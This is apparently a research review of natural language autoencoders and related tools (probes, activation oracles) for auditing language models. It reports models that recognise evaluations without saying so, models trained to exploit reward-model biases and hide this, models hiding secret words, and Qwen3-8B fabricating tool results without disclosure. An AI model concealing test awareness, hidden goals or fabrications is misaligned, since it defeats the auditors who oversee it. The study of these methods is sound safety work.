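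The explanations mentioned that even numbers earn a reward. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in five explanations of the activation at the end of the code, averaged the resulting vectors, and added the average at that one position. The model then gave odd numbers more often than it did with no vector or a random vector added, and all its answers were still numbers. The researchers took this as evidence that the explanation captures a belief that affects which number the model chooses. But the behaviour itself changes with small details of the prompt, and it did not seem to occur on the public version of the model.

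Šekrst and Geld accept that the state affects the choice, but not that it must be a belief. It could equally be a representation of the instructions or a tendency towards a certain output. The vector carries the content of the edit, so the model may react as it would to a prompt saying that even numbers lose points.

A vector made by changing "rabbit" to "mouse" in an explanation might push the model towards writing about mice even if the original explanation was wrong about the rabbit. Researchers could test this by adding a false mention of a rabbit to the explanation of an unrelated poem, making the same edit, and seeing whether the model starts writing about mice. If it did, the experiment would mainly show that the reconstructor can express "mouse" as an activation.

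### Changing what the model should believe

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked explanations of a model's suspicion that it was being tested. They changed conditions that should make the suspicion stronger or weaker, and looked at whether the explanations changed too. They took explanations from 50 random positions in each of Opus 4.6's responses, and counted a transcript as showing awareness if a grading model found awareness of an evaluation in any of the 50. The grader agreed with two of the researchers on 97% of 186 explanations.

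| Condition | Expected effect on awareness | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluations compared with real use | Higher in evaluations | Above 5% on 10 of 16 evaluations; 4% in real coding sessions |
| Steering towards or against awareness | Higher or lower | As expected on all six evaluations they steered in both directions |
| More realistic prompts | Lower | Equal or lower on all eleven evaluations, with several differences within the noise |

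On 7 of the 10 evaluations above 5%, the model never mentioned being tested. If the explanations are right, an auditor who reads only the model's words would miss its awareness of being tested in those 7.

The researchers warn that the measure isn't calibrated, so a score of 20% doesn't mean the model assigns a 20% probability to being tested. The score also depends on how many positions they sample. Suppose 1% of the explanations in every transcript mention a test. With 50 random positions, 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39%, of transcripts would count as aware. With ten positions, about 10% would. The scores can therefore be used to compare awareness between conditions, but not to measure how strongly the model believes anything.

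The measure can also miss awareness of being tested that the model states outright. On the blackmail evaluation, the model stated this awareness in more transcripts than the NLA detected it in. The responses were several thousand tokens long, and most of the 50 positions were away from these statements. Even the explanations from positions right next to a mention of a test did not refer to one.

Šekrst and Geld object that a state which only registers artificial-looking prompts would respond the same way, and this applies to all three comparisons. Some of the study's examples support their objection. The grader counted "Consistent with swebench task format" as awareness, but the model could recognise a benchmark's format without concluding that it is in a test, just as a teacher recognises an exam question in a textbook. Of 50 transcripts from real coding sessions, two counted as aware, and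 both were conversations about designing evaluations, so the explanations had probably picked up the topic.

Researchers could try to separate a question's format from the model's belief that it is being tested by keeping a benchmark question unchanged and adding strong evidence that a real customer needs the answer. A measure of format should stay the same, while a measure of belief should fall. This assumes that the evidence convinces the model.

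### Simpler ways to find out

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give two reasons for using an NLA rather than asking the model afterwards whether the transcript came from an evaluation, although asking would take far fewer resources. First, the model can reread the whole transcript when it answers and make connections it had not made while responding. Second, a deceptive model might lie. The verbalizer sees only one activation and is rewarded for reconstruction, so the researchers speculate that it would draw fewer new conclusions and might report honestly even if the model would not.

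An NLA adds less when a capable model can answer a question from the text alone. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Qwen3-8B judged facts about authors better from NLA explanations than from the text, but Claude Opus 4.8 did much better than Qwen from the text alone.

Linear probes, which developers train on labelled activations, are another simple option. According to Denamganaï's review, probes scored a random deceptive answer by Llama-3.3-70B higher than a random honest one between 96% and 99.9% of the time. But the probes also responded to some scenarios that were merely about deception, which is much like mistaking a conversation about evaluations for an evaluation.

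A probe is the more natural choice for a specific question, such as whether an answer is deceptive. Its output can't include a made-up story about a Korean king, and it takes little enough compute to run on far more text. But its developers have to choose the question in advance and find examples with known answers, so a probe would not have led anyone to suspect that Opus 4.6 took an English speaker for a Russian.

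Neither tool is much use if the transcript already gives the answer. Denamganaï describes a study by Parrack and colleagues that compared a monitor reading only the transcript with the same monitor given probe scores as well. The scores helped only a little, and they made the monitor worse on the one dataset where the text was enough to tell whether an answer was true.

### Models with planted secrets

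Researchers have no correct description of a model's internal states to compare against, but they can train a model to hide something they already know and test whether an audit uncovers it. For an audit by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, other researchers had trained a version of Haiku 3.5 on documents about a fictional Oxford study. The study listed 52 supposed biases of reward models, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate. Further training taught the model to exploit 47 of them and hide that it was doing so. An auditing agent succeeded if it showed that the model knew it was exploiting known biases.

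In a typical successful audit, the agent asked for a recipe, noticed that the model had added chocolate, and found NLA explanations that described this as an instance of known reward-model biases. SAEs trained on the same kind of generic data as the NLA did not reliably help. They revealed features for individual habits, such as adding chocolate, but not the idea that connected those habits.

The NLAs' advantage disappeared when agents could search just the pretraining data, because searching for "reward model" led almost immediately to the fictional study. NLAs also didn't significantly increase the number of odd habits that agents found. They mostly helped agents connect a habit they had already noticed to its cause.

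Three features of the audit make it easier than a real one. First, the NLA read a layer just before the middle of the network, where earlier work had found a feature for reward-model bias. NLAs for a later layer mentioned individual biases but not reward models, and auditors of a new model wouldn't know which layer to choose. Second, the researchers had revised the grading rubric to give credit for evidence from the model's internals, the kind an NLA provides. Third, the verbalizer began as a copy of the secretive model, so its weights already contained the fictional study. It might have recalled the study from a hint in the activation, even if the model was not using that knowledge at the time.

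Blasi Núñez and colleagues avoid this last problem. They took NLAs for four ordinary models and applied them to versions that other researchers had trained to hide a secret word, with 20 different words for each model. The verbalizer had no way of knowing which word each version was hiding. For each neutral prompt, they subtracted the ordinary model's activation from the secretive model's, and had the verbalizer describe the difference:

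Δh = h(secretive model) − h(ordinary model)

The descriptions named the secret word for most of the secretive models. The signal was strongest at positions before the user's prompt, so nothing the user wrote could have revealed the word.

A further check compared each secretive model with the others. The NLA mentioned most words considerably more often for the model hiding them. "Book" was an exception, which the NLA mentioned often for every model. Without this comparison, the model hiding "book" would have looked like one of the clearest successes.

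The researchers then trained the NLA for Qwen2.5-7B to describe differences, with an extra reward for naming the secret word. On secretive models not used in training, it named the right word 35.8% of the time, up from 9.2%, and mentions of other models' secret words mostly stayed below 2%. The improvement for Gemma-3-12B was smaller, from 5.9% to 10.0%. Rewarding the right word makes this supervised training, which was possible only because the researchers knew the secret words.

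NLAs did less well on a broader secret. Blasi Núñez and colleagues used three versions of Qwen2.5-7B trained on harmful medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous sports. This kind of training can make a model misbehave more generally. An agent used each tool to work out what the training had done, and a grader scored its conclusion from 1 to 5.

| Method | Average grade |
|---|---|
| Activation difference lens, which needs no training | 3.55 |
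| Activation oracle | 3.18 |
| NLA | 2.67 |
| Questions to the model, without access to activations | 1.80 |

The explanations usually opened with a description of the genre, such as a blog-style article, and mentioned the subject of the harmful training only in passing. The agent took the genre as the main finding because it kept recurring. Recurring details can help an auditor, but they can also mislead, because some of them come from the verbalizer's own tendencies.

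### Behaviour that nobody planted

*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* uses faults that the model already has, which makes its tests closer to an ordinary audit. In one test, Qwen3-8B gets a clerical task, such as looking up an identifier, that it cannot complete because a tool is broken. The study keeps only the cases where Qwen reliably makes up the missing information without disclosing this. NLA explanations sometimes contain phrases such as "mock license records", which suggest that the model is representing the information as made up. Only about 1% of explanations from transcripts without made-up information contain such signs. Results varied a lot between training runs, and the setup shows that the information is false but not that Qwen represents it as false.

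A second test checks whether explanations can reveal why the model made a mistake. Qwen sees 30 multiple-choice questions with the right answer marked, followed by one with a wrong answer marked. If it picks the marked answer but gets the question right without the mark, the mark must have influenced it. If it gives the same wrong answer either way, the mark made no difference. A judge reads the explanations and tries to distinguish the two cases. Its performance improved during the first 100 rounds of NLA training and then stalled, and giving the NLA more layers or earlier positions did not help.

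Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) ran the broadest test so far in *Would This Change Your Answer?* They built a system that searches for unexpected behaviour in language models and runs experiments to explain it. In one case, a model misstated the range of a function, and renaming the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b" changed how often it did so.

The prediction task uses the outcomes of these experiments. Karvonen and colleagues labelled the claim that an edit matters as true if the edit changed the rate of the behaviour by at least 50 percentage points, and as false if it changed the rate by at most 15. The false claims were also plausible, because the system had selected them for testing. An agent based on Opus 4.8 read the transcript and estimated the chance that each edit would change the behaviour. Some agents could also use an activation oracle, an NLA or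 another tool up to five times. Karvonen and colleagues chose these tools because each had helped in earlier audits of models with planted secrets.

Agents with any of the tools predicted the outcomes no better than agents that only read the transcript. Three of the four researchers had also worked on the original NLA study, so they had little reason to want this result.

Success on planted facts has therefore not carried over to explaining ordinary behaviour so far. One possible reason is that planted secrets are unusually easy to find. Training repeats them until they affect activations almost everywhere, sometimes before the user has written anything, while a passing suspicion may have a much weaker effect. Denamganaï's review adds that the way researchers plant a secret strongly affects how easy it is to find, and that many models trained to lie don't verifiably believe the opposite of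 what they say. For those models, the planted answer that researchers check descriptions against may itself be wrong.

The activations may also contain little information about what the model would do if the prompt were different. In that case, better explanations wouldn't improve the predictions, but an NLA's description of what the model believes now could still be correct. None of the experiments here on behaviour that nobody planted, including Karvonen and colleagues', tests beliefs directly.

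Denamganaï proposes a test whose answer can't be inferred from the transcript. Researchers would run the same text through a model twice, steering the model towards a different persona each time. The transcript would not show which persona was active, so a verbalizer that identified it more often than chance would have to be using information from the activation. The researchers would need to confirm the persona independently, perhaps from how the model continues the text. They would also need to check that steering had not produced activations unlike any in the verbalizer's training data. Even then, the test would cover only personas that the researchers had induced.
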